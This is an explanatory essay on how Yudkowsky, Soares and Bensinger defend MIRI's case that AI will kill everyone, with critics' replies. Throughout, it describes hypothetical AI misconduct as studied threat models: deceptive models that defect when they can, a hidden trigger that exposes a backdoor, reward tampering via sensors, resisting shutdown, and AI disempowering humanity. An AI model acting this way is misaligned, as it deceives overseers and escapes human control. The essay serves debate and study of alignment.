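# How Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger defend the clarity of MIRI's case for AI doom

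## What MIRI's pessimists believe and what it means to call their case legible

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders think that advanced AI built with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, its first aim was to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it, a problem researchers now call alignment. MIRI spent much of the next two decades on that problem. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time, and today the institute campaigns for a halt to AI development.

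Yudkowsky's colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger have done much of the public defending alongside him. Soares, MIRI's president, used to be a software engineer at Google and, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page, is the main author of most of its mathematical research agenda. Bensinger works in communications at MIRI, but he notes on his profile on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early blog posts, that he writes for himself unless he indicates otherwise.

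Many critics of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger also worry about AI but dispute the three writers' confidence. They find the reasoning behind it too vague, or too dependent on private intuition, for an outsider to check. The three answer that they have written the reasoning down, repeatedly and at length, and that critics have not engaged with its central points.

### The argument in outline

Yudkowsky set out the case in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he posted in June 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science.) The post has 43 numbered points, and he introduced it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The main argument is much shorter than the full list, since many of the points rebut particular proposals and the last seven discuss the state of the field, where he complains that nobody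 else had written such a list.

The pessimists' case starts with how capable AI could become. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why AI should stop near the human level in science or strategy either. A sufficiently capable system with an internet connection would not need an army. In his standard example, it emails a commercial laboratory to order custom proteins, then gets an unwitting person to mix them, producing microscopic machinery that can build deadlier machinery. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a system could do, not as a forecast.

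In 2022 Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already knew why an AI would act this way, and told the rest to look for a different introduction. The revised edition on MIRI's website, last updated in May 2025, adds two ideas that explain why. Orthogonality is the thesis that a system can be very good at finding means to almost any goal, so an intelligent system need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the observation that very different goals call for the same means, including resources, self-improvement and freedom from interference. A system with no concern for people would therefore have reason to disempower them, even without malice.

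So the builders must get the system's goals right on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, but the first failure at a dangerous level of ability would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the lethality to this.

Developers therefore cannot make a system safe by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it while it is too weak to do great harm, then rely on its good conduct to carry over when it has new options. Yudkowsky expects its ability to carry over but not its good conduct. Soares later named this divergence the sharp left turn. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but cannot correct a goal that matches the trainers' wishes in every training case and departs from them elsewhere, because that goal produces no error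 during training. His precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet humans went on to invent contraception. He acknowledges that this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer can't avoid the danger by staying with weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one. He guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader would therefore have to use its AI for some large act that stops the others, which he calls a pivotal act. His placeholder example, which he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. On this argument, any AI strong enough to stop the other developers is too strong to test safely.

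Much of the case depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. One reply to the post pointed out that many alignment researchers expect the danger to grow gradually, with no project far ahead of the others and plenty of early misbehaviour and smaller disasters. If they are right, there is no single first try, and years of catching failures as they appear take the place of the pivotal act. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect sudden gains (chiefly human prehistory again), but a reader who rejects them can accept most of the list and still be far from certain of doom.

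Yudkowsky also limits his argument to what people will manage in the time they have and on the first attempt, though his rhetoric makes these limits easy to miss. He does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that they could write the textbook themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries.

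The other hedge concerns the word "alignment". Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or a machine with perfect values, so the objection that he sets the bar too high fails. But the low bar also makes his conclusion harder to establish, because he has to show that people will almost certainly fail even at this very modest task.

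### Four senses of "legible"

One forum commenter found the theories of the alignment researcher Quintin Pope much clearer, more predictive and easier to put into words than Yudkowsky's. These are at least two complaints, possibly three, and a case could have one of these faults without the others. Much of the dispute over whether MIRI's case is "legible", meaning that an outsider can check it, comes from treating four properties as one.

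A case is *stated* when the people making it have published their reasons. A racing tipster who predicts winners but never explains the choices has not stated a case, even though anyone can check the predictions against the results.

A case is *followable* when a competent outsider can trace each step from the text and report it correctly. A published proof that only its author's former students can understand is stated but not followable.

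The published reasons are *sufficient* if they justify the degree of confidence claimed. The argument "Most new restaurants close, so this one certainly will" is easy to follow, but its premise doesn't justify the word "certainly".

Finally, a case is *testable* if it yields predictions that could count for or against it before the catastrophe. An engineer's sound calculation that a bridge will snap under forty tonnes may be enough reason to close it. But if the bridge shows no strain under lighter traffic, no one can check the calculation by watching the bridge until a forty-tonne lorry drives onto it.

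"AGI Ruin" plainly meets the test of being stated, but it is less clear whether it can be followed. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a post by a reader who found the original too long and too loosely organised, is evidence that an outsider can extract the structure, but that doing so takes work. The reader headed the section on what Yudkowsky means by alignment with words to the effect that an AI is aligned if it causes no existential catastrophe. As philosophers usually define it, an existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which some people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its prospects. By Yudkowsky's test, an AI that left such survivors would count as a success. So even a sympathetic and careful reader changed the standard. The slip, if it is one, is small, but the whole claim rests on this definition. Bensinger's attempts at a more orderly version in 2023, and the book that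 Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, are relevant both to whether the case can be followed and to whether it is sufficient.

Readers also disagree about whether MIRI's case can be tested. Yudkowsky answers the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one reader calls this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Another replies that we can say something sensible about the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. That is a fair reply to the general complaint, but climatologists can check their models against past climates, and we have no record of past superintelligences that would allow a similar check.

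### "Death With Dignity"

Two months before the list, on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a shorter and more notorious piece, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opens by asserting that humanity obviously will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Doubling the chance of survival, he writes, would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Since a goal like that motivates nobody, he suggests helping humanity die with slightly more dignity instead, and defines dignity as humanity's log odds of survival.

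The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, so it adds about one bit. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% also adds about one bit, though the increase in probability is about 170 times as large. Log odds therefore show progress that looks negligible in percentages. Ten bits would turn odds of 1 to 999 into 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. Yudkowsky acknowledges that enough dignity would amount to survival, but warns his readers not to count on it.

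Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so if two projects would each have a known effect on the chance of survival, both scales favour the same one. Using log odds changes how the work feels. Yudkowsky presents the idea as mainly an emotional reframing, and he does not recommend resignation.

Most of the post's argument defends this attitude. Yudkowsky warns against adopting a hopeful assumption just because all is lost without it, since people who do this once tend to do it again, and each assumption takes them further from the real world. He also argues against lying to keep spirits up, because people who will need to coordinate later must be able to believe one another. These arguments have some force at any level of risk, but he offers very little support for the odds themselves. He says that MIRI failed to solve alignment, that the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher,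 have no chance of working in time, and that Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks might at best produce a warning, which managers would find reasons to ignore. He adds that if the more careful companies did hold back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. These are all conclusions, and a reader who did not already share Yudkowsky's picture of the problem would find most of the reasons for his pessimism missing from the post.

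Some readers could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant the post seriously. It was dated April Fool's Day, and it ends with an imagined questioner asking whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say later, and tells the questioner to work out what is true. One reader downvoted the post and complained that the ambiguity gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support. They also asked MIRI's leaders to explain how the post related to the institute's actual strategy.

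A long reply followed, which Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed. Bensinger wrote it, since the writer cites MIRI figures from "a survey I ran a year ago", which is Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He explained that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although "0%" was not meant literally. He confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances very low. But he denied that MIRI had given up, that it required its staff to think in terms of dignity, or that everyone on its research team put the chance of success below 5%.

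Bensinger's survey provides numbers for the last point. It asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 17 MIRI staff he approached, five researchers answered, with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median for all 44 respondents, who came from several organisations, was 30%. The question covers other outcomes besides extinction through misaligned AI, so the three who answered 70% or lower could not consistently have put the chance of such an extinction above 70%. Bensinger acknowledged that the MIRI sample was thin, but it suggests that near-certainty was the view of some people at MIRI and that others could work there without sharing it.

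Yudkowsky had used the phrase about dying with more dignity in a discussion published the previous November, and *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply that accepts his realism and rejects his slogan, reports that he says much the same on other days of the year. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that he had no worked-out view or was hiding one. But the episode does count against followability at a very basic level, because attentive readers who knew MIRI's work could not tell which sentences were assertions, or on whose behalf Yudkowsky was making them. The reply also did not settle how pessimistic he was. If "0%" is not literal, it might stand for 4% or for 0.1%. Those are more than five bits apart on his own scale, so evidence good enough for the first figure could fall far short of the second.

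In the exchange beneath the reply, Bensinger objected to what he took to be a demand that pessimists meet a higher standard than optimists before they share a probability. The reader answered that they objected to Yudkowsky announcing an extreme probability without explaining his reasoning or what had changed since he was less gloomy, not to the number itself. Bensinger had already pointed to the long chat logs that MIRI had been publishing to explain its thinking. He added that he thought MIRI had publicly made three of the points the reader welcomed as news several times before, but he conceded that a post gathering MIRI's main conclusions was overdue.

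## Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else wrote the list

In April 2022 Bensinger treated the lack of a summary post as MIRI's failing, but two months later Yudkowsky presented it in *AGI Ruin* as everyone else's. In points 37 to 43, the last on the list, he argues that nobody else had written such a document because nobody else could. If so, almost no one in the field could check or extend his work.

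### The argument of points 37 to 43

Yudkowsky starts by describing how scientists usually discover that a problem is hard. A young researcher ignores the warnings of older ones, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth project on AI had no veterans to warn them, and thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. If the first serious failure in alignment kills everyone, the field will never have any veterans, so Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to adopt the veteran's pessimism now.

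He thinks they haven't. In his view most of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and the field cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Hiring famous talent from elsewhere would not help much either, because people who shone where feedback was quick and clear may do worse without it, and funders could not judge their work unless he stood over them. (He does give better odds to gifted people who have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties.)

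Yudkowsky argues that the field lacks the ability to notice lethal difficulties without somebody pointing them out. He writes that he worked them out "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody prompted him, and admits that he doesn't know how to teach the skill. In point 41, he treats writing the list as a test of this ability. He is certain that some of his analysis is mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction", and holds that finding and fixing the mistakes takes "the same ability as the ability to write this document" before he published it. He infers that others lack this ability because apparently nobody else wrote it, "despite my having had other things to do" for about five years. He concludes that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

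Yudkowsky allows one other explanation, that somebody may have known all of this but been unable to write it up comprehensibly. He is not particularly hopeful about that, but he lists it as a way his picture could be wrong in humanity's favour.

In points 42 and 43, Yudkowsky extends the complaint from people to plans. He writes that worlds that survive have a written, public plan, and that their leading researchers look for flaws in their own proposals. He says our world has no plan without gaping holes that he can immediately point out.

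This is an awkward position for someone defending the clarity of his case. Calling the case clear implies that anyone can read the reasons on the page, yet Yudkowsky also warns that reading the document and agreeing with it does not make anyone a peer of its author. He is talking about who can do new basic research, and there he has a point, since many students can follow a proof that they could never have found. But those students can often spot a bad step in a proof too, and a critic needs only that ability. Yudkowsky treats the ability to find flaws as the ability to write the whole list unprompted, which rules out the ordinary way outsiders check an argument. This also weakens his own position, because if the list certainly contains mistakes and nobody else can find them, readers can't learn how much the mistakes matter, and their agreement should count for as little as their objections.

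The case for doom doesn't depend on this claim. The revised edition of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website drops points 37 and 39 to 42 but keeps the first 36. It also keeps the judgement that the field can't recognise real progress, so a reader who trusts it still has a reason to discount what other researchers say.

### What others had already published

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post that the complaint was "ridiculously unfair". He argued that anyone writing an overview of AI safety has to choose among many relevant thoughts, so no two people will write the same overview. He then went through the 36 technical and strategic points and matched nearly all of them to earlier work by himself, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant. He set a few aside as answers to particular bad plans.

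Hubinger also checked his own matching. He drew three points at random, replaced one that he considered an answer to a bad plan, and quoted the earlier source for each. Another commenter went through the results:

- Point 14 is about dangers that first appear when an AI could really overpower its makers. Hubinger quoted *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he had co-written, on an AI that behaves well until it detects a good opportunity to defect. The commenter accepted this as a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general idea.
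- Point 15 warns that rapid gains in ability may break many safety assumptions at once. The commenter noted that Ngo's passage argued only that rapid gains were likely, though they did not press the objection.
- Point 32 concerns training an AI to imitate human text. Hubinger's passage discusses whether imitation could make an AI capable enough to be competitive. Yudkowsky's worry is that an AI which imitates people that well must contain thinking as powerful as theirs, and therefore dangerous. The commenter thought Hubinger "quite off the mark" here.

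Three points are a small sample, but they suggest that Hubinger exaggerated when he said that others had covered every core technical idea. They also show that other researchers were working on the same problems before June 2022, which makes it hard to believe that only one person in the field could see them.

The same commenter thought the list was a much clearer and franker account of why the likely course of events ends in doom than anything Hubinger cited. That may well be true, since Hubinger's sources were spread over more than a dozen documents, but it is praise for the writing. If other people had the ideas and Yudkowsky explained them better, his exception nearly describes what happened.

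A commenter called Vaniver agreed that little in the list was unpublished, but thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else seemed to be discovering new items to add. Vaniver imagined Yudkowsky reading *Risks from Learned Optimization* and finding one of his old ideas presented more respectably. This version of the complaint is easier to test, and Yudkowsky tested it by inviting Hubinger to name foreseeable difficulties missing from the list, with bonus points for any that Yudkowsky hadn't invented himself.

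Hubinger replied with five points off the top of his head. One concerns adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. This can fail because some conditions are easy to recognise but very hard to produce. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of a specific, very large number. It can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but its trainers can't find the pair, so they can't construct the input that would expose the model.

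Another argument starts from Rice's theorem, which establishes that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Hubinger infers that researchers can't in general inspect a model's inner workings and select for the behaviour they want. They may still be able to check for some internal feature that guarantees that behaviour. For example, a program with no instruction for deleting files will never delete one, and an inspector can establish this without predicting what else the program does. Strictly, the theorem is about programs with no limit on their inputs or running time. Someone could in principle try every input to a finite network, but not in practice.

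Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, urged Hubinger to turn the five into a post and keep going for as long as possible. He added that he had meant the list for "difficulties more central than those". Another commenter answered that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central. Yudkowsky had shifted from claiming that nobody else could write the list to claiming that what others would add to it mattered less, a judgement about priorities on which competent people can differ.

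Yudkowsky also qualified his phrase "empty string". Vaniver thought it fitted badly with Yudkowsky's own account of his early thinking, and Yudkowsky replied that it had been a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ed Regis, Vernor Vinge and Max More had, in effect, told him that the subject was important. So he had some help in knowing where to look, and it is hard to see why similar help should count against anyone else.

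One commenter had already made a "somewhat similar" list of sources of AI risk, which is close to a counterexample. They had argued against MIRI's plan to build a safe AI as early as 2004, and until recently had been consistently more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Yet they put the chance of a good outcome at about 20%.

### Christiano's comparison

Later in June, Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which sets out 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the last of them with point 41. Christiano thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize writing one. He sees its main contribution as collecting points that people had already made and ranting about them, so he thinks it reflects mostly on Yudkowsky as a writer. He adds that the choice of which ideas count as important comes largely from Yudkowsky's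 personal interests.

Christiano compares Yudkowsky's list with a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. He counts about 20 technical difficulties in the list and at least ten of the same type and severity in the ELK report. About half of those ten overlap with the list, and he considers the other half, if anything, more important because they bear on strategies that people might really use.

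One overlapping difficulty is that an AI whose goal is defined by sensor readings can tamper with the sensors. If developers reward it whenever a camera shows an undamaged building, it can earn the same reward by feeding the camera a false picture. Yudkowsky describes the same problem in points 18 and 19.

A second difficulty arises when developers try to encourage honesty by rewarding quick answers, hoping that an AI can report what it knows faster than it can work out what a human would believe. A trained AI may search for a method of answering and then apply whatever it finds. The time penalty then covers the search as well, and a slow, dishonest method may be quicker to find than a fast, honest one. Hubinger's five seem to include the same problem, which is that a preference developers build into training may not carry over to a search the model runs itself. So two of the field's better-known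 researchers had seen a difficulty that Yudkowsky did not list.

One commenter skimmed the ELK report and could not find a single list of difficulties in it. The reply was that the report deals with one central problem and shows where each possible solution fails in turn, and that a bulleted list would not obviously have been better. Christiano listed ten difficulties only in a footnote to his answer to Yudkowsky. That footnote can't pass the test in point 41, because he wrote it after Yudkowsky had published, but the ELK report came earlier and contains the substance.

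Others thought that capable people had better things to do. One commenter said that Christiano, Soares, John Wentworth and Ajeya Cotra could have written the list but chose to spend their time elsewhere. Someone replied that, as they understood him, Yudkowsky did not believe even Soares could have produced enough of it unprompted. If so, a close colleague who shares most of Yudkowsky's pessimism would fail the test, and failing it is poor evidence that a researcher does not understand the problem.

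### Bensinger's reply to Rogstad

Eric Rogstad asked on Twitter why anyone else would have written the post, since it was a collection of Yudkowsky's thoughts. If the complaint was that nobody else had explained why safe AI is hard, he asked, what about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*?

Bensinger answered in the voice of an imagined Yudkowsky, blunter than his own. In that voice, he wrote that the list was true as far as he knew and that its details mattered. He said humanity needed a full and detailed understanding of the problem, rather than "a convincing-sounding essay" to win people over, so that it could do the engineering work of solving it.

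That is a good answer to the point about Bostrom, since a book can persuade readers that a problem exists without helping anyone solve it. It is a weaker answer to Hubinger and Christiano, because technical papers count for at least as much as a numbered list if the aim is for researchers to understand the difficulties well enough to work on them. Rogstad then asked why this post was the first version of the list, when Yudkowsky's earlier essays and the documents Hubinger had linked already existed.

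The exchange led to a debate about what a surviving world would look like. One participant suggested that in most such worlds, researchers would have steered away from huge, opaque neural networks from early on. Thomas Kwa objected that this reasoning runs backwards. It estimates how likely our situation is if humanity survives, when what we want is the chance of survival given our situation:

P(survival | our world) = P(our world | survival) × P(survival) / P(our world)

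Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of surviving worlds have no plan at this stage and 90% of doomed worlds have none. Someone who began at even odds and then learned that our world has no plan should put the chance of survival at 25%, which is bad news but far from certain death. Kwa suspected that the same method would have led him to predict nuclear annihilation. Christiano also doubts the premise, because he doesn't think surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for.

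### "Why privately?!"

In a comment on Christiano's post, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research said they had written a private list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out. Eleven of its points matched Christiano's, including the point that other researchers hadn't written a list of lethalities because they didn't think it was worth prioritising. The student also knew of no other field that held newcomers to Yudkowsky's standard, and said that nobody expects climate researchers, for example, to have discovered climate change for themselves.

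Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. He suggested that the same fear explained why the tone of discussion about AI risk had changed so quickly once he became the first to say outright that everybody was dead.

The student gave several reasons, in order of importance. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work. As an unknown newcomer, the student risked looking self-important, and someone better established would probably write a better rebuttal. The student was also generally anxious about posting, and had been angry enough about the list to worry about sounding angrier than they would later endorse.

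Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky. One told him that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post about the uselessness of everyone else's attempts, people stop proposing plans and most conclude that they should keep quiet. Another said this happens when a community leader habitually condescends to people who ask questions. Yudkowsky doubted that he was the main cause. He thought a person so easily cowed would be unlikely to write a list of disagreements with him at all, and he suspected that the student had also feared a hostile reaction from others.

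Readers of the original post were divided about its tone. A master's student in machine learning warned that it would scare away the person who might solve the problem, while another reader said that Yudkowsky's bluntness had changed their life decisions. Yudkowsky replied to one critic that he had spent years being more polite, and that people had nodded and carried on as before. These comments can't show how many people he silenced, because they come only from people who decided to speak.

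Still, the question Yudkowsky put to the student undermines point 41. If researchers can hold back a list of objections because they fear how it will be received, they can also hold back a list of reasons why everyone will die. By his own account, people had held back from talking that way until he went first. Yet in point 41 he considers only whether others lacked the insight or the ability to write, not whether they were reluctant.

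Silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody has an answer to an argument. Some people had objections ready but kept quiet, and others nearly kept quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On AGI Ruin* (2022) that he had not planned to respond, partly because he feared making stupid errors, but did so after anonymous sponsors paid for his time. Yudkowsky was still right to want the objections made public, because other people can't test an unpublished rebuttal or be persuaded by it.

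Others did respond, in posts that link to Yudkowsky's list. One from June 2022 disputed that an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error, the DeepMind alignment team gave its opinions on his arguments that August, and further lists of disagreements followed in 2023 and 2024. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, published objections to particular passages, including the one that draws on human evolution. Anyone who still says critics have no answer has to show what is wrong with the answers they gave.

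## Soares's claim that critics and research plans miss the central difficulty

In the summer of 2022, Soares made a more specific version of Yudkowsky's complaint about the field. He described one difficulty that he thought every workable plan would have to address, then reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that most avoided it. Outsiders can check this argument more easily than a claim about who has the talent to see problems. Several of the researchers he discussed replied.

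### The sharp left turn

The difficulty, as Soares put it in *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), is that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. He imagines a developer called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue the objectives OpenMind describes in English. They learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, which OpenMind takes as a sign that they will accept shutdown. They also learn not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as any others, so OpenMind decides that alignment was easy.

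In Soares's scenario, one system then becomes good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it could threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He calls this the sharp left turn. He means that the system gains something like the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which doesn't require it to rewrite its own code. He predicts that whatever taught the system to reason accurately will still work in its new situation, but whatever taught it to accept shutdown will not.

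He expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. Those lessons share a logical structure, so Soares pictures good reasoning as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system's goal is a "free parameter", and no similar well pulls it towards what the developers wanted. Better reasoning also undermines habits like accepting shutdown, because survival is useful for almost any goal.

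Soares's main example, like Yudkowsky's, is the evolution of a species that uses birth control. He adds that the apes before us couldn't have eaten or mated for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Humans can, yet we still eat because we enjoy food. Someone who had watched only the apes would have thought their motives well suited to reproduction. Soares also uses evolution to argue that the change will be sudden, pointing out that humans now far outdo other animals in speed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can move.

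Soares acknowledges the usual replies: a government might have a slightly weaker AI that can restrain the dangerous one, or perhaps humans pulled ahead of other animals only because they invented culture, which AI can't invent a second time. He offers no further argument, and remarks that not believing in the hard problem is "one surefire way to avoid tackling it". That is true, but it gives a doubter no reason to believe in the problem. Soares admits that he is summarising his position here rather than defending it.

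In a comment on Soares's next post, Quintin Pope (the replies name him) questioned the comparison with evolution. He argued that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping the brain's reward circuits and way of learning, and that each person's goals then grew out of experience. Pope thinks training an AI is more like this learning from experience, of which we have billions of examples, whereas the human species evolved only once. He argued that someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to abolish them after gaining great power. One reply objected that people's habits fail in new surroundings too, as when someone raised among trustworthy neighbours moves somewhere rougher and is easily exploited.

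Another commenter pointed out that the comparison gives very different results depending on its starting point. The aim of spreading genes is a poor guide to modern behaviour, but the behaviour of our distant ancestors is quite a good one, since they also told stories, made friends and ate. AI developers choose the situations in which their systems learn, so the second comparison may suit them better. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, returned to the subject after the philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Harms agreed with MacAskill that the analogy is informative in some ways but of limited value, and said the most basic difference is that evolution wasn't trying to do anything. So the example shows that training towards a goal can produce a different one, but it is weak evidence about how often this will happen.

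### "Death by problem not assailed"

Soares says many people think he is pessimistic because he considers alignment an extraordinarily difficult technical problem. He calls this "flatly false" and one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views. He thinks alignment is about as hard as other scientific fields that people have mastered, with the added difficulty that they probably have to master it before spending much time with AGI. He despairs because almost nobody is working on the hard part.

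A month later, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares went through research plans one by one and tried to show that they miss the central difficulty. Bensinger helped with the writing and editing. Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". In a footnote, he counted about three lines of research supported by MIRI, and one or two others, that might help with the central problem if they succeeded. He classed at least nine approaches as assuming the problem away or hoping to avoid it. He acknowledged that MIRI did well in this count because it funds, or offers to fund, most of the people whose work he thinks might help. He also said that he had spent a few years on the problem himself and failed.

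The distinction between a hard problem and a neglected one matters because more researchers could do a lot about neglect. People can easily miss it because Soares also expects that, at the last decade's rate of progress, the MIRI-supported research would take about a century to produce the understanding that alignment needs. Most people would call that extraordinarily hard. Soares answers that only three to six people were doing this kind of work, and that fifty might get there sooner.

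### Eliciting latent knowledge

Most of the July post consists of imagined conversations between Soares and other researchers. In one, a character based on the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt defends the ELK project at Christiano's organisation. The character would train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the main AI knows, including any thoughts of deceiving people. A third system would use these reports to bring out bad behaviour during training. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps, could then remove that behaviour.

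Soares objects that after a sharp left turn, the AI may be learning in ways that bypass gradient descent, as humans gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Its trainers may then have no easy way to correct it. He also objects that the AI's concepts may become unreadable, just as a scientist who had learned to decode what apes see would be unable to decode their descendants' thoughts about topology. Even if the reporting system kept up, it would have made the same turn as the main AI, and the developers would have to find a way to keep the reporting system honest.

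Christiano replied that he had already considered several ways in which an AI might gain abilities that gradient descent didn't give it directly. It might run its own search for good ideas, or habits of thought might compete inside it until the strongest took over. It might also deliberately improve its own thinking, or build new algorithms that bring new risks. He regarded some of these as real problems but none as fatal. He argued, for example, that an AI that is aligned when it starts to redesign its thinking will also want the new version to be aligned, and can help keep it that way.

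Christiano also thought Soares had misunderstood the reporting system. The developers update it after every small step of training, so at each step they only have to turn a good reporter for the old model into a good one for a slightly different model. It isn't a separate AI that tries to decode an alien mind from outside. Christiano asked what computation the AI would be running when this step-by-step approach failed, and why.

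Another commenter, writing as one of the people working on ELK, thought Soares's description inaccurate. The project doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is deceptive, because the AI might not know. It aims to get answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to judge whether an action would have good consequences. The commenter added that ELK was never meant to deal with the sharp left turn. Soares was therefore right that ELK doesn't solve his problem, but he criticised it as though it were meant to.

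A different reader supplied some of the detail that Christiano wanted. In this reader's scenario, each training step is followed by a long period in which the model thinks, learns and plans for itself, perhaps for a billion subjective seconds. The turn could then happen between two steps, and the developers' next update would come too late. This is a specific claim about how future AI will learn, and people can argue about whether it is likely. Another commenter thought that Soares made his version of the problem much harder than necessary by believing in this kind of shift from gradient descent towards learning on the job.

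### Ngo and Shah

In another dialogue, Soares argues with what he calls "a fairly straw version" of someone who shares the intuitions of Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, or Rohin Shah of DeepMind. This character finds him "characteristically overconfident" and argues that natural selection never tried to make humans care about spreading their genes, so developers who do try to instil a goal might succeed with a little cleverness. The character adds that an unexpected idea might make the whole problem easy. Soares replies that he has considered many clever ideas and can see why they would fail, and he asks for a specific one. The character can only suggest paying attention to the system's goals while training it and hoping for the best.

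Shah accepted much of this. He agreed that his plans don't engage with the sharp left turn, because he thinks it unlikely and works on the dangers he does expect. He found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought it so likely, and wanted to see more work on that question. He also had more of a plan than his imaginary counterpart. He wanted to make human oversight as good as possible at catching problems in both an AI's results and its reasoning. He suggested that if minds can be highly capable in more than one way, strong oversight during training might lead to a safer kind.

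Ngo said that he was worried for the same reasons as Soares but couldn't see why Soares was so confident. He tentatively gave Soares's view a probability of 20%. He granted that hoping for ideas nobody has had yet must look unfalsifiable, but he took it as a reason to look for them.

Someone who gives a problem a one-in-five chance of being real has not missed it. Soares partly allows for this in another dialogue, where he says that people may not believe in the problem and that he'd be interested to hear why. But in his title and tally, he doesn't distinguish between researchers who overlooked the turn and those who considered it and thought it unlikely. The second group needed an argument that the turn is likely, and he had cut that argument short in June.

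Soares's complaint about priorities is more convincing. If there is a 20% chance that this problem will kill everyone, a handful of researchers is far too few. Ngo seems to agree, since he wanted more people to prepare for the possibility that alignment is hard and said that posts like Soares's helped.

### How concrete the argument has to be

Christiano's deeper objection was to the way Soares argued. He said it would be "not crazy" for Soares to think the hopes for ELK were too vague to be worth engaging with, but that he felt much the same about Soares's reasons for thinking alignment is hard. Talk of a "capabilities well" didn't help him until someone described the well and explained why particular approaches would fail in it. He suspected he understood Yudkowsky and Soares better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but he still couldn't tell how they had reached their conclusions, "since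 your thinking is happening in private".

In a reply, someone who was apparently John Wentworth accused Christiano of assuming that making the problem concrete could not be the hard part. According to the reply, researchers often notice that many plans fail in a similar way before they can say exactly what the failures have in common. Ignoring that impression until somebody has made it precise is, on this view, like claiming to know nothing about an updated covid vaccine until the last clinical trial is over.

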